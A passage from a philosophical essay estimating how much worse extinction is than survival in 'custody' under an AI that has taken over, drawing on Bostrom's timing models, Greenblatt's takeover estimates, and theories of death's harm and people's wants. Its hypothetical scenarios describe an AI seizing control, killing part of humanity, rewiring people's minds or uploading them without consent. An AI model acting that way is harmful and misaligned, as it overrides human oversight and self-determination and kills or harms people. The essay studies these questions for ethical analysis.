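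A commenter sympathetic to person-affecting views said, under a forum post of Thornley's paper, that the repugnant version of splitting didn't seem so bad because it is worse for nobody. The commenter compared it to one person choosing an extremely long life that is barely worth living over a shorter, wonderful one, and argued that if that choice is a mistake, the fault lies in adding up welfare within a life. Thornley replies in the paper that the branches have interests too, and that each lives a mediocre life while being connected, in every way that matters, to someone who could have had a wonderful one. Thornley admits to having run out of arguments about the sacrifices for the far future, and finds both versions about equally implausible.

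The commenter also proposed giving the best branch full weight and each further branch a fixed fraction of the previous branch's weight. If the fraction is a half, any number of equally good copies is worth at most twice one person's life. Free humans with unlimited copies would then have 640 billion weighted life-years, compared with 208 billion for survivors in custody who can't copy themselves, so L would be about 0.68. With a fraction of 0.9, L would be about 0.94.

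## When existing people could have lived for centuries

Under presentism, custody had an L of 0.35, assuming that people now alive would live another 40 years if humans kept control. But humans who kept control might cure ageing. Suppose existing people would then live another 1,400 years on average, but only the usual 40 under custody. They would lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years even if the takeover killed nobody, so L would be 0.97. This calculation excludes future generations and copies of anyone.

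The figures 40 and 1,400 come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on how soon people should build AI far more capable than any human.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside "arcane" matters such as digital minds with moral status. He also leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which he says "might never get done" in a note at the head of the forum version. This is a big omission, given that Bostrom himself made the astronomical waste argument.

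His simplest model has two options, which are to build superintelligence now or never to build it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

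(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%, or to 67% if those lives would also be twice as good.

Later models let people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

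| How the model values years of life | Best delay |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| Same discount, and life with superintelligence is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Same again, with diminishing returns to life | 8.4 years |

The assumptions make little difference here, but they matter a lot if research can't reduce the risk. In that case, if all years count equally, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Adding only the 3% discount makes never launching the best choice at a 50% risk.

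Bostrom summarizes his practical view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He adds that the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

### Objections to the model

In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the simple model then favors killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years each, which is more than 40. The commenter thought almost everyone would find such a deal horrible. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations,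 because the 3% who survive the deal could have descendants. The simple model can't represent this difference, which is close to the one in Parfit's comparison of the two wars.

Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk below which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were the same. The killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, and some people object to such inequality in itself. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on values the model leaves out. Adding diminishing returns to the model lowers the threshold, but the model still doesn't distinguish a certain loss of some share of people from an equal chance of losing everyone.

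The same commenter found that even a little concern for future generations changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model that counts all years of life equally is after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

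Other critics objected that existing people want other things besides years of good life, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom thought concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. He thought wanting the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

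The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found that division of labour infuriating. He thinks the paper's restriction to existing people gives Bostrom deniability, because he can argue for haste and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also criticised the paper for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

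Bostrom answered similar complaints under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view, or one bloc in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several views. He pointed out that his earlier papers had analysed the impersonal perspective in the same one-sided way. He also conceded that people might well quote the new paper misleadingly. On consent, he used the analogy of surgery, where the patient presumably makes the final decision but it is still useful to analyse the options.

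Häggström has a point about the paper's rhetoric, since it presents the surgery analogy as a plain statement about superintelligence rather than as a consequence of one moral view. But this doesn't affect the arithmetic, and anyone who holds a person-affecting view still has to say how much existing people would lose in custody.

### What custody would cost existing people

Bostrom doesn't put a value on custody, so this illustration is ours, using his figures. Suppose the AI kills nobody and leaves people with the 40 years they would have had without superintelligence. Bostrom's risk threshold then equals L, the break-even chance of extinction.

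| Average years left under human control | L, all years equal | L, diminishing returns | L, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 1,400 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 0.99996 | 0.9994 | 0.30 |

The diminishing-returns column uses Bostrom's medium curvature of 0.26, which he takes from health economics. The value of *T* years is then proportional to *T* to the power 0.74, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times. This makes custody look only slightly better. The curvature would have to be about 0.8 for L to fall to a half at 1,400 years.

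A 3% discount matters far more, because the next 40 years then contain 70% of the value of living forever. The table treats lifespans as fixed, whereas Bostrom's models use a constant yearly risk of death, which raises L from 0.30 to 0.44. Several commenters called 1,400 years arbitrary and asked why he hadn't used a million or a billion. A longer benchmark moves L even closer to 1 if all years count equally, but makes almost no difference with the discount.

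With the discount, L also varies greatly with age. For someone with 65 years left, L under custody is only 0.14, because most of what that person values is still to come under either outcome. For someone with eight years left, L is 0.79. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young to want superintelligence soon, and for the same reason they would lose more of their future's value in this kind of custody.

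Some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete and that more years add little. On this view, which Bostrom calls "full cup", L is close to 0 if custody lets people reach old age. He rejects the view because he thinks its supporters confuse having lived a long time with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people still value their lives, but it can't show how much anyone would value life after 700 years.

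#### Long life under an AI

The illustration also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that custody brings no cure for ageing. An AI able to take over the world could probably work out how to keep people young, and treating eight billion people would use very few of its resources. If everyone in custody also lived for 1,400 years in equally good conditions, L would be 0. If 35% of people died in the takeover, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and the rest lived that long, L would be 0.35 again.

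Bostrom suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be close to 100%, since a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. This conclusion requires survivors to live longer than people do now. If people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, a takeover that killed half of them and left the rest with 40 more years would reduce the average to 20. Survivors would need more than 80 years each to raise the average above 40. On a person-affecting view, it therefore matters a great deal whether the AI shares life-extending medicine with survivors.

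A long life is no benefit if it is bad. One commenter objected that Bostrom had left out futures worse than death, such as permanent, inescapable servitude. If life under the AI is as bad as a free life would have been good, L is 1.03 for 40 years of custody and 2 for 1,400 years.

Nor does human control guarantee long lives. Humans could keep control by never building superintelligence, and everyone now alive might then die at an ordinary age. In that case ordinary life under custody has an L of 0, as in the table's first row. Medical research or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) might still extend lives without superintelligence. Some commenters complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely this was. He replied that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer, but that longevity research had been slow and few people had chosen cryonics.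 If researchers cured ageing before a takeover, survivors might be able to keep the treatment.

### Sharing out the stars among people alive today

An AI could cure everyone's ageing and still keep the rest of the universe for itself. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers how much existing people could gain from resources in space. If nobody now alive will live long enough to use them, the main harm of extinction for a person-affecting utilitarian is the loss of about 40 years of life per person, which Bostrom put in the same range as the harm from world poverty and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of living that long below 1%, given the poor record of technological forecasts.

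The gain also depends on what people could do with so many resources. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into welfare in new ways, by expanding people's minds or letting them live through billions of subjective years. Suppose free humans have a 1% chance of giving each existing person a billion such years, and that everyone otherwise lives for 1,400 years, as they would in custody. That chance adds an expected ten million years per person, so L is 0.9999. Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 reduces it only to 0.995.

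Carl Shulman developed the argument in 2019 on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, in reply to the philosopher Michael Plant, who had used a necessitarian view to argue for helping existing creatures in the near term. Plant reasoned that almost anything we do changes who is born later, so the people of the far future don't count. Shulman replied that existing people might still be alive in the far future, because they might live extremely long lives or copy themselves. If they ran on faster hardware, they could also fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Because that experience would come sooner, a discount on calendar time would reduce its value less. If free people thought a thousand times faster and valued their lives accordingly, the 0.30 in the table would become 0.9993.

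Shulman also considered aliens in distant galaxies. Our influence can't travel faster than light, so the aliens alive when it arrives will be the same ones whatever we choose now. Necessitarianism therefore counts them. If a free human civilisation would have helped them and an AI wouldn't, they lose that benefit under both custody and extinction, which pushes L towards 1. This argument requires long-lived aliens and generous humans, and the AI might help the aliens too, so it supports a high L less strongly than long human lives do.

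Gustafsson and Kosonen make a more careful case in *Prudential Longtermism*. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our actions affect that person's expected well-being mainly through effects in the far future, which they take to begin after 100 years. They assume that a 30-year-old has 50 years left, or about 770 if ageing stops and the yearly risk of death stays at 0.13%. On these figures, an 8% chance of benefiting from a cure for ageing is enough to put most of the person's expected years more than a century away. If free humans had that 8% chance and people in custody had none, L would be about 0.54 for such a person.

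They also describe a reason to give distant years less weight. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, made up of overlapping links such as memories. Over centuries a person might keep very little of their present mind. If each year preserves 99% of the connection to the year before and the losses multiply, even an endless life is worth only about 99 years to the person now. An ordinary 40 years in custody would then have an L of 0.67, even compared with endless life under human control. A year counts for less only because the person living it is less connected to the person choosing, not because the person choosing is impatient.

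Custody or extinction could remove the chance of a long free life before anyone knew whether such a life was possible. Waiting to find out whether scientists cure ageing therefore doesn't help with either, although someone could wait before planning for the year 2900.

Someone who accepts a high L on these views can still act differently from a total utilitarian. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that their kind of longtermist would accept more existential risk from AI, because faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time for people now alive. A total utilitarian can wait a century for a safer AI while losing almost no value, but nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then.

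### Diminishing returns as the dividing line

Greenblatt has argued that the distinction between person-affecting and impersonal views is the wrong one to focus on. He thinks people who say they hold person-affecting views usually mean that they care about what existing people want, with diminishing returns, and not that they want to turn galaxies into ever more happy years for eight billion people.

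Suppose the AI leaves humans a billionth of the reachable resources, and everyone lives equally long in custody and under human control. If welfare rises in proportion to resources, L is 1 − 10^−9. If it rises with their square root, L is still 0.99997. Custody is much less bad than extinction only if welfare rises closer to logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in resources adding the same amount of welfare. A billionfold increase then adds nine of these equal steps. If living in custody instead of dying is worth 27 steps, L is 9/(27 + 9), or 0.25.

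Nobody knows how much a person could gain from a galaxy, and present-day evidence about money or life expectancy is little help in estimating it. But the assumption about what free humans would gain can matter as much as the choice of moral view. A presentist who counts all years equally and expects free humans to cure ageing gets an L of 0.97 for ordinary life in custody, while a total utilitarian who expects free humans to stay on Earth gets 0 if custody supports the same number of equally good lives.

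Greenblatt thinks diminishing returns would also bring longtermists and person-affecting utilitarians closer to agreement on when to build AI. He guesses that longtermists should keep delaying until another year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. He puts the threshold at about one percentage point for a person-affecting utilitarian whose returns diminish steeply above a present-day American standard of living and after 500 years of life. He expects the two to make much the same decisions in most cases.

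## How bad death in a takeover is for the person who dies

On a person-affecting view, the main reason to prefer custody to extinction is that death is bad for the people who die. Presentism's L of 0.35 came from counting each death in a takeover as the loss of 40 good years. Epicurus would have counted each death as no loss, because he thought being dead harms nobody.

### Whether death harms the person who dies

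The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs Epicurus's argument. It assumes that only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, that only painful ones are bad in themselves, and that anything else is bad for her only if it causes her to have bad experiences. Being dead isn't an experience, and the dead don't have any, so being dead isn't bad for her. Dying can still hurt, so on this view an AI would harm people if it boiled the oceans, but not if it killed everyone in their sleep.

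Broome points out in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that if death does no harm, continuing to live does no good. On a person-affecting view, painless extinction would then be no worse than a human-directed future, and L would be undefined because its denominator would be zero.

One weak point in the argument is the claim that things harm us only through the experiences they cause. Things can also help or harm us by preventing them. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it spares her pain, and being knocked out just before a happy occasion would be bad for her because she would miss it.

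Epicurus also argued that death can't harm us while we are alive, because it hasn't happened yet, or afterwards, because we no longer exist. Broome agrees that there is no time at which death harms anyone, but he denies that this makes it harmless, because a life can be worse as a whole for ending early even if no moment in it is worse. Similarly, cutting the last chapter of a book makes the book shorter without removing words from any remaining page.

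Broome uses the same analogy against neutrality about creating people. The world might be worse without a certain child even if it is worse for nobody, just as the book is shorter although no page is. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore needs a reason to accept the analogy for death but reject it for birth. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) offers one in *Death*. A person who dies had a life to lose, whereas Beethoven's childlessness was no misfortune for the children he never had. On this view, a loss must be a loss for someone, but it needn't happen at any particular time.

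### One death, two sizes

Nagel's explanation of why death is bad, the deprivation account, is now the most widely accepted one. On this account, death is bad for a person because it prevents the good life she would otherwise have had, and it is as bad as that life would have been good. If the life it prevents would have been miserable, death is good for her.

How much life a death prevents depends on the alternative. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 50 more years in custody, or 1,400 more if free humans cured ageing. If the AI kills her, she loses 50 years compared with custody and 1,400 compared with human control. Custody itself would deprive her of the other 1,350 years, so her personal L is 1,350/1,400, or 0.96. The 50-year figure measures the value to her of being spared by an AI, and the 1,400-year figure measures the value to her of preventing a takeover that would kill her.

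Neither calculation requires knowing what would have happened if she had not died as she did. Broome argues that one never needs to know this to make a decision, since one can compare the options directly. Direct comparison helps with a problem McMahan (1988) discusses in *Death and the Value of Life*, where another cause would soon have killed the victim anyway. Suppose an engineered virus kills her on Monday and the AI would have boiled the oceans on Friday. She loses only four days compared with what would have happened without the virus, but she still loses 50 years compared with custody.

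One objection to the larger figure is that missing out on something is not always a misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies before handing it over. Your life is much worse than it would have been, but it seems odd to say that the death harmed you. Perhaps missing 1,350 extra years is like missing the lottery money. Nagel considers whether a limit that is normal for a species can be a misfortune for its members, since blindness isn't one for a mole. He is inclined to think that death can be, because people already know the good they will lose, whereas moles have never known sight. Death at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years, and he suggests that it may be a tragedy now, just a more common one.

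L doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares how good the outcomes are. A life with the lottery money can be better than one without it, even if going without is no misfortune.

Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, objected that nobody regrets the ages they missed before birth, so it makes no sense to regret the ages after death. Nagel replied that a person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else, but he was not fully satisfied with this. Robert Nozick had imagined people hatching from spores that had existed indefinitely, who could therefore have been born thousands of years sooner. Missing those years would be a pity, but it wouldn't feel like the prospect of death, and Nagel suspected that the deprivation account leaves something out. Whatever it leaves out may matter little here, because people in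 custody with ordinary lifespans also die, so being spared would only postpone that part of the harm.

### Connection to a later self

The deprivation account has its most awkward results at the start of life. It implies that the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence, because the earlier someone dies, the more life they lose. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, reports that the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with 2.5 million other deaths. If people thought that a fetus lost more by dying than a young adult does, they would presumably treat miscarriage research as urgent, but they don't, even though many believe that life begins at conception.

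The philosopher Ben Bradley, who defends the deprivation account, suggests that the harm to the fetus could be enormous but matter less because the fetus has a lower moral status. Millum finds this unconvincing because people seem to think that miscarriage does the fetus only a small harm, not an immense one that they can ignore.

Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account, set out in his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, agrees with them. As McMahan explains in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strongly she is connected now to herself at the time she receives it. These connections include memories, beliefs, desires and character traits that last until then, and they usually weaken over the years. A newborn has almost no such connections to the adult it would become, so if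 it dies, the life it loses is almost like someone else's.

The table applies both accounts to three people whom an AI kills in a takeover. It assumes that in custody the newborn would have lived another 80 years, the 30-year-old another 50 and the 80-year-old another nine, and that under human control each would have lived another 1,400. It also assumes that all years are equally good. For the time-relative account, the newborn's connection to its future starts at 0.1 and the adults' at 1, and each connection then falls to 99% of its previous value every year.

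| Age at death | Deprivation: loss against custody | Deprivation: loss against human control | Time-relative: loss against custody | Time-relative: loss against human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 1,400 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,400 | 39 | 99 |
| 80 | 9 | 1,400 | 8.6 | 99 |

Compared with custody, the newborn loses most on the deprivation account and least on the time-relative one.

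The starting value of 0.1 is a guess. Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, proposes that death starts to be bad for a fetus at 28 weeks, around when it can probably feel pain. He thinks lost years should count almost fully by 18 to 24 months and fully by age five. He stresses that nobody has worked out how much self-awareness should count relative to memories or desires. On his proposal, a five-year-old with 75 years left would lose 52 weighted years by dying rather than living in custody, more than any adult would. McMahan thinks the worst age to die is later. Millum resists this because of what he calls an anti-snobbery principle, that an intellectual's death is not significantly worse than an unemployed couch potato's. An account that gave full weight only to sophisticated life plans would violate this principle.

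Discounting for lost connection reduces the value of very long lives even more than it reduces infants' losses. The 99-year limit on the present value of an endless life comes from the formula *w*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of the connection that each year preserves. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention that the value could exceed this limit if life kept getting better. When *w* is 99%, welfare would have to grow by just over 1% a year, indefinitely, for the total to grow without limit.

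This gives the 30-year-old an L of 0.61, down from 0.96. But L depends heavily on the rate of fading. It is 0.94 if each year preserves 99.9% of the connection and 0.08 if each year preserves 95%. Nobody has measured this rate for a life of several centuries, and free people might use technology to preserve more of their memories.

The newborn's L is 0.45. The starting value of 0.1 doesn't change this, because it reduces both losses equally. Its only effect is to make newborns count for less in the sum of everyone's losses. Fewer than one person in fifty is under a year old, so the choice between the accounts matters far more for long lives than for infants.

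### When to measure the connection

Broome argues that the time-relative account is incoherent. In his example, a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years unless a doctor treats it now, and she can treat only one. On the account, the adult now has the stronger interest in living beyond those 30 years, so she should treat the adult. But in 30 years the former baby will have more to lose, so she should then wish she had treated the baby. Millum replies that the relevant connection is the one each person will have to their future at the time of death, so she should treat the baby.

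This answer seems to have the odd consequence that an AI harms the newborn in the table more by sparing her than by killing her. Suppose the AI spares her, and she dies in custody at 80, missing the 1,320 further years that human control would have brought. By then she is fully connected to her future, so her death deprives her of 99 weighted years. If the AI had killed her as a baby, she would have lost 9.9.

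A point of Bradley's resolves this. If a doctor cures you and you die of something else ten years later, that death may deprive you of many more years, but you can't blame the cure, because you wouldn't have had those years without it either. Likewise, killing the baby would not have given her the 1,320 years. Whether sparing her was good for her depends on how the lives she could have had compare, and sparing her gave her 80 good years instead of none.

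McMahan raises a further difficulty about people harmed very early in life. A child born with a serious condition may grow up to have friends, a partner and ambitions she would never have had without it. As an adult, she can reasonably be glad of her actual life, even if a healthier one would have been better. People who were babies at the takeover might feel the same about growing up in custody. On McMahan's account, much of their loss would then frustrate no interest they ever have, whereas adults would lose a free future they already cared about. He concedes that most people still think it is seriously wrong to injure a fetus. The argument also applies less well to the lost centuries, because an 80-year-old who is glad of her life in custody may want more of it.

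### Rewiring and uploading

An AI could keep people biologically alive and still do something very like killing them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are rewired to approve of the AI, or if they are changed without informed consent in a way that they would consider at least as bad as dying or that makes them an extremely different person. He also counts uploading someone without consent, which means scanning their brain and running it on a computer, as death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection, taking into account what happens to them afterwards.

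Nagel describes a case much like rewiring. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. He doesn't mind, but most people would call it a terrible misfortune for him. Nagel thinks it is nearly as bad as death, because of the life the man could have had.

How close survival under AI custody comes to being as bad for a person as death depends on the account of why death is bad. Suppose an AI rewires everyone so that they are as happy as before and live the ordinary lifespans they would have had if free, but have only a fifth of their former connection to their later selves.

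| How rewiring counts | L |
|---|---|
| Deprivation account, if only happiness matters | 0 |
| Time-relative account | 0.8 |
| As death, by Greenblatt's definition | 1 |

The deprivation account can give a higher figure if knowledge or independence is good in itself, as Nagel's example suggests. The time-relative account handles partial changes better than a yes-or-no definition. For example, an AI that changed only people's opinion of AI, and not their marriages or memories, might preserve 95% of the connection and take away 5% of the value of their futures.

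Losing psychological connection to one's future self reduces the value of future pleasures much more than it reduces the badness of imminent pain. McMahan imagines learning that someone will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stays conscious, and then torture your body. It would still be rational to fear the torture. So mistreating people would still harm them even if their minds were rewired first.

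Uploading may be the more likely borderline case because it takes so few resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the resources an AI could reach, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. Philosophers disagree about whether those people would survive. Parfit thought that a perfect replica would be as good for him as ordinary survival. McMahan thinks that what matters in survival requires the same working brain, so he would have no self-interested reason to look forward to his replica's future. If McMahan is right, uploading that destroys the brain is as bad for people as death, even when they agree to it, and Greenblatt's definition undercounts the losses. If Parfit is right, a forced upload into a good life may do a person very little harm, provided the simulation is conscious and there is someone to enjoy that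 life. Forcing it on them could still be wrong.

### When everyone dies at once

Both accounts measure only how bad a death is for the person who dies. Nagel sets aside its effects on other people and any objective value it may have. Adding up these losses across eight billion people gives the last deaths no special importance. Going from 99% of people dead to everyone dead adds 80 million deaths, or about 1% of the total, whereas Parfit thought that this step made a far greater difference than the first 99% of deaths. Any additional loss would have to come from something else, such as the absence of people who would have been born later or the end of projects that the dead had hoped others would continue.

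Counting grief would narrow the gap in badness between custody and extinction, because a takeover that kills half of humanity leaves four billion people to mourn the rest, while extinction leaves nobody to grieve.

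## What existing people want besides staying alive

People write wills, plant trees that take a century to grow and give money to research whose results they won't live to see. Measuring a takeover's harm to existing people in years of life leaves these concerns out. A preference-based view includes them by ranking outcomes according to how fully they satisfy existing people's wants, with stronger wants counting for more. The version discussed here is person-affecting, since a want counts only because some existing person has it. But people can want things to happen after their deaths, including the births of people who don't exist yet.

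### Four wants and three outcomes

Suppose someone divides 100 points among four wants by how much each matters to them. The table shows what share of each want each outcome satisfies, assuming a takeover in which nobody dies under custody.

| Want | Points | H | K | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Children and grandchildren living well | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Projects and cultures continuing | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
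| Humans directing their own future | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points satisfied | 100 | 100 | 77 | 0 |

L is 0.23. The numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones. Someone who puts 40 points on self-direction and 20 on each of the other wants gets an L of 0.52. If the takeover kills 35% of people, Greenblatt's average for takeovers short of extinction, the original weights give an L of 0.46, because each person and each child then has a 65% chance of surviving.

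The zeros for extinction are slightly too low, because people who want factory farming to end would get what they want, and so might the few who want AI to inherit the universe.

### Existing people and possible people

Lukas Gloor's framework for population ethics starts from interests and goals like these. He doubts that anything is valuable independently of what someone cares about. Existing people's goals are mostly settled, so respecting them gives fairly clear guidance. But neither the number nor the goals of possible people are fixed. One possible person might accept a serious risk of misery for the chance to exist, while another would rather not exist than take the risk, so nobody deciding whom to create can satisfy both.

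Gloor separates minimal morality, which is roughly "don't be a jerk", from ambitious morality, which is for people who want to do as much good as they can. He thinks several kinds of ambitious morality are defensible, so one person may concentrate on helping people who already exist and another on creating happy people. Minimal morality still forbids both of them from overriding other people's settled goals and from creating minds destined for constant misery, even if they also give those minds a strong wish to exist.

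On this framework, custody has no single correct L. Someone devoted to existing people might get 0.23, and someone devoted to possible happy people might get almost 1, as on the total view, without either making a mistake. Both could still condemn the takeover, since even a takeover that kills nobody overrides what nearly everyone wants.

Gloor also recommends that longtermists ask how much other people care about the far future, because the answer partly determines how much the far future matters. A total utilitarian will object that 10^32 happy lives don't become less valuable because people today are indifferent to them. But this objection assumes the kind of objective value that Gloor rejects, so the two sides disagree about what ethics is before they even consider custody.

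### Why people need others to live after them

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent, and a cancer researcher might well stop working, since a cure would come too late or help patients only briefly. Yet the same researcher works happily today knowing that she may die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own, because much of what we care about depends on it.

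Part of the horror comes from the early deaths of people we love, so Scheffler turns to a case without early deaths. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no baby has been born for more than 25 years and humanity is slowly dying out. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. (By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death.) He thinks the loss might extend even to reading novels and eating good meals, though probably not to friendship or relief from severe pain.

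Scheffler admits that this is speculation about how people would react. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, replies that value and meaning might hold up well in both scenarios. People might also find enough other worthwhile things to do and still be right to regret what they had lost.

Custody without children closely resembles James's infertile world. Her authoritarian British government promises "freedom from fear, freedom from want, freedom from boredom", but the characters grow apathetic anyway. An AI could probably keep the first two promises better than any government. But if Scheffler is right, an AI that allowed no births might still be unable to give people the excellent lives that philosophers imagine for the last generation.

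If people in custody could still have children, they would have most of what Scheffler thinks people need, because later generations would remember the dead and carry on their traditions. He also thinks people need humanity to outlast them by a long, indefinite time, but not forever. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding, which is funny because the end is billions of years away. A few thousand years of custody on one planet would probably be long enough, so the galaxies humanity never settles, which account for most of the loss on the total view, hardly matter here.

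Some activities need more than people to continue them, however. Scheffler says that our values take shape against the assumption that human life is a "thriving, ongoing enterprise". People in custody could keep a religion or a football club going, but a campaign to change how the world is governed would be pointless if the AI made all such decisions. Cancer research is a less clear case, because AI medicine might make it redundant under custody but might also do so in a human-directed future with an aligned AI. Custody itself mainly undermines projects that aim to influence large decisions, which is why the table gives projects and cultures 0.5 instead of 0.

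An AI might also change human culture beyond recognition. In a footnote, Scheffler considers whether people care only that their values survive. If so, the survival of humans without those values would be no comfort. He thinks most people hope their values will last, but also want humans to survive even though later generations will change in unwelcome ways. A new species of non-human persons might offer some consolation, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival. This suggests that the AI's own survival would make up for only a little of what people lose in extinction.

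### Humanity's own value and debts to the past

Scheffler explains why humanity's survival matters to people now alive. In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick instead holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which leaves open what has to survive. Finneron-Burns points out in *'Humanity'* that Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely to continue. Frick imagines humans living on as separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge of the one before. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be gone. An AI that repeatedly erased human history could bring this about without killing anyone.

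Frick also holds that cherishing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. The Great Sphinx can last without anyone building more sphinxes. Finneron-Burns answers that humanity is more like a forest, which dies out unless new trees replace the old ones. On Frick's account, then, preserving humanity requires new people, but perhaps not many. Ten million people with a rich culture might preserve most of the value he sees in humanity.

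She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. In her examples, humanity ends if a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone lives a wretched life, even though the species survives. People living comfortably on Earth under AI rule seem to meet this definition, at least at first. But she mentions that people might become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and centuries of comfortable custody could have that effect.

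In an earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns takes a much narrower, contractualist position. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to principles that allow it. She argues that only the suffering, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people count against extinction, not the loss of civilisation. By the same reasoning, objections to a bloodless takeover would have to be based on its effects on particular people, such as the distress of knowing that they had lost control for good.

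People may also want to avoid extinction because of their ties to past generations. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* about existential risk, has pointed out that someone may be moved by Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. They might feel strongly that theirs should not be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 others. Custody preserves the chain of births, along with many languages and customs. But if each generation also owes the next the freedom it inherited, people in custody can't meet that obligation.

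The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones that come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually. If he is right, existing people's wants are a major part of the case for human survival, and custody satisfies many of them.

### Whether wants count after death

Suppose that people's wants about the world lapse when they die, since nobody is left after extinction to be disappointed. If humanity goes extinct, the person in the table then loses only the 40 points for staying alive, because their wishes about grandchildren, culture and self-government no longer count. They still lose 23 points under custody, so L rises from 0.23 to about 0.58.

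This version implies that if a mother dies in a takeover, her losses are the same whether or not her children die a minute later. Most parents would disagree, and Scheffler's asteroid example suggests that many people without children would too. The example is good evidence that people want things they will never experience, but weaker evidence that a person's life goes worse if such a want goes unfulfilled after they die. A preference-based view can count the want without making the second claim.

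If people's wants still count after they die, we have to decide whose to include. Many of the 100 billion people who have lived wanted their religions to last forever. Free humans have abandoned some of those religions and will probably abandon more, so an AI that kept every surviving tradition unchanged might satisfy the wants of the dead better than human control would. The view can avoid this result by counting only the wants of people alive when the choice is made, including their wants about later events. But it is hard to explain why a person's wants should count for centuries if they die the day after a takeover, but not at all if they died the day before.

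### An AI that changes what people want

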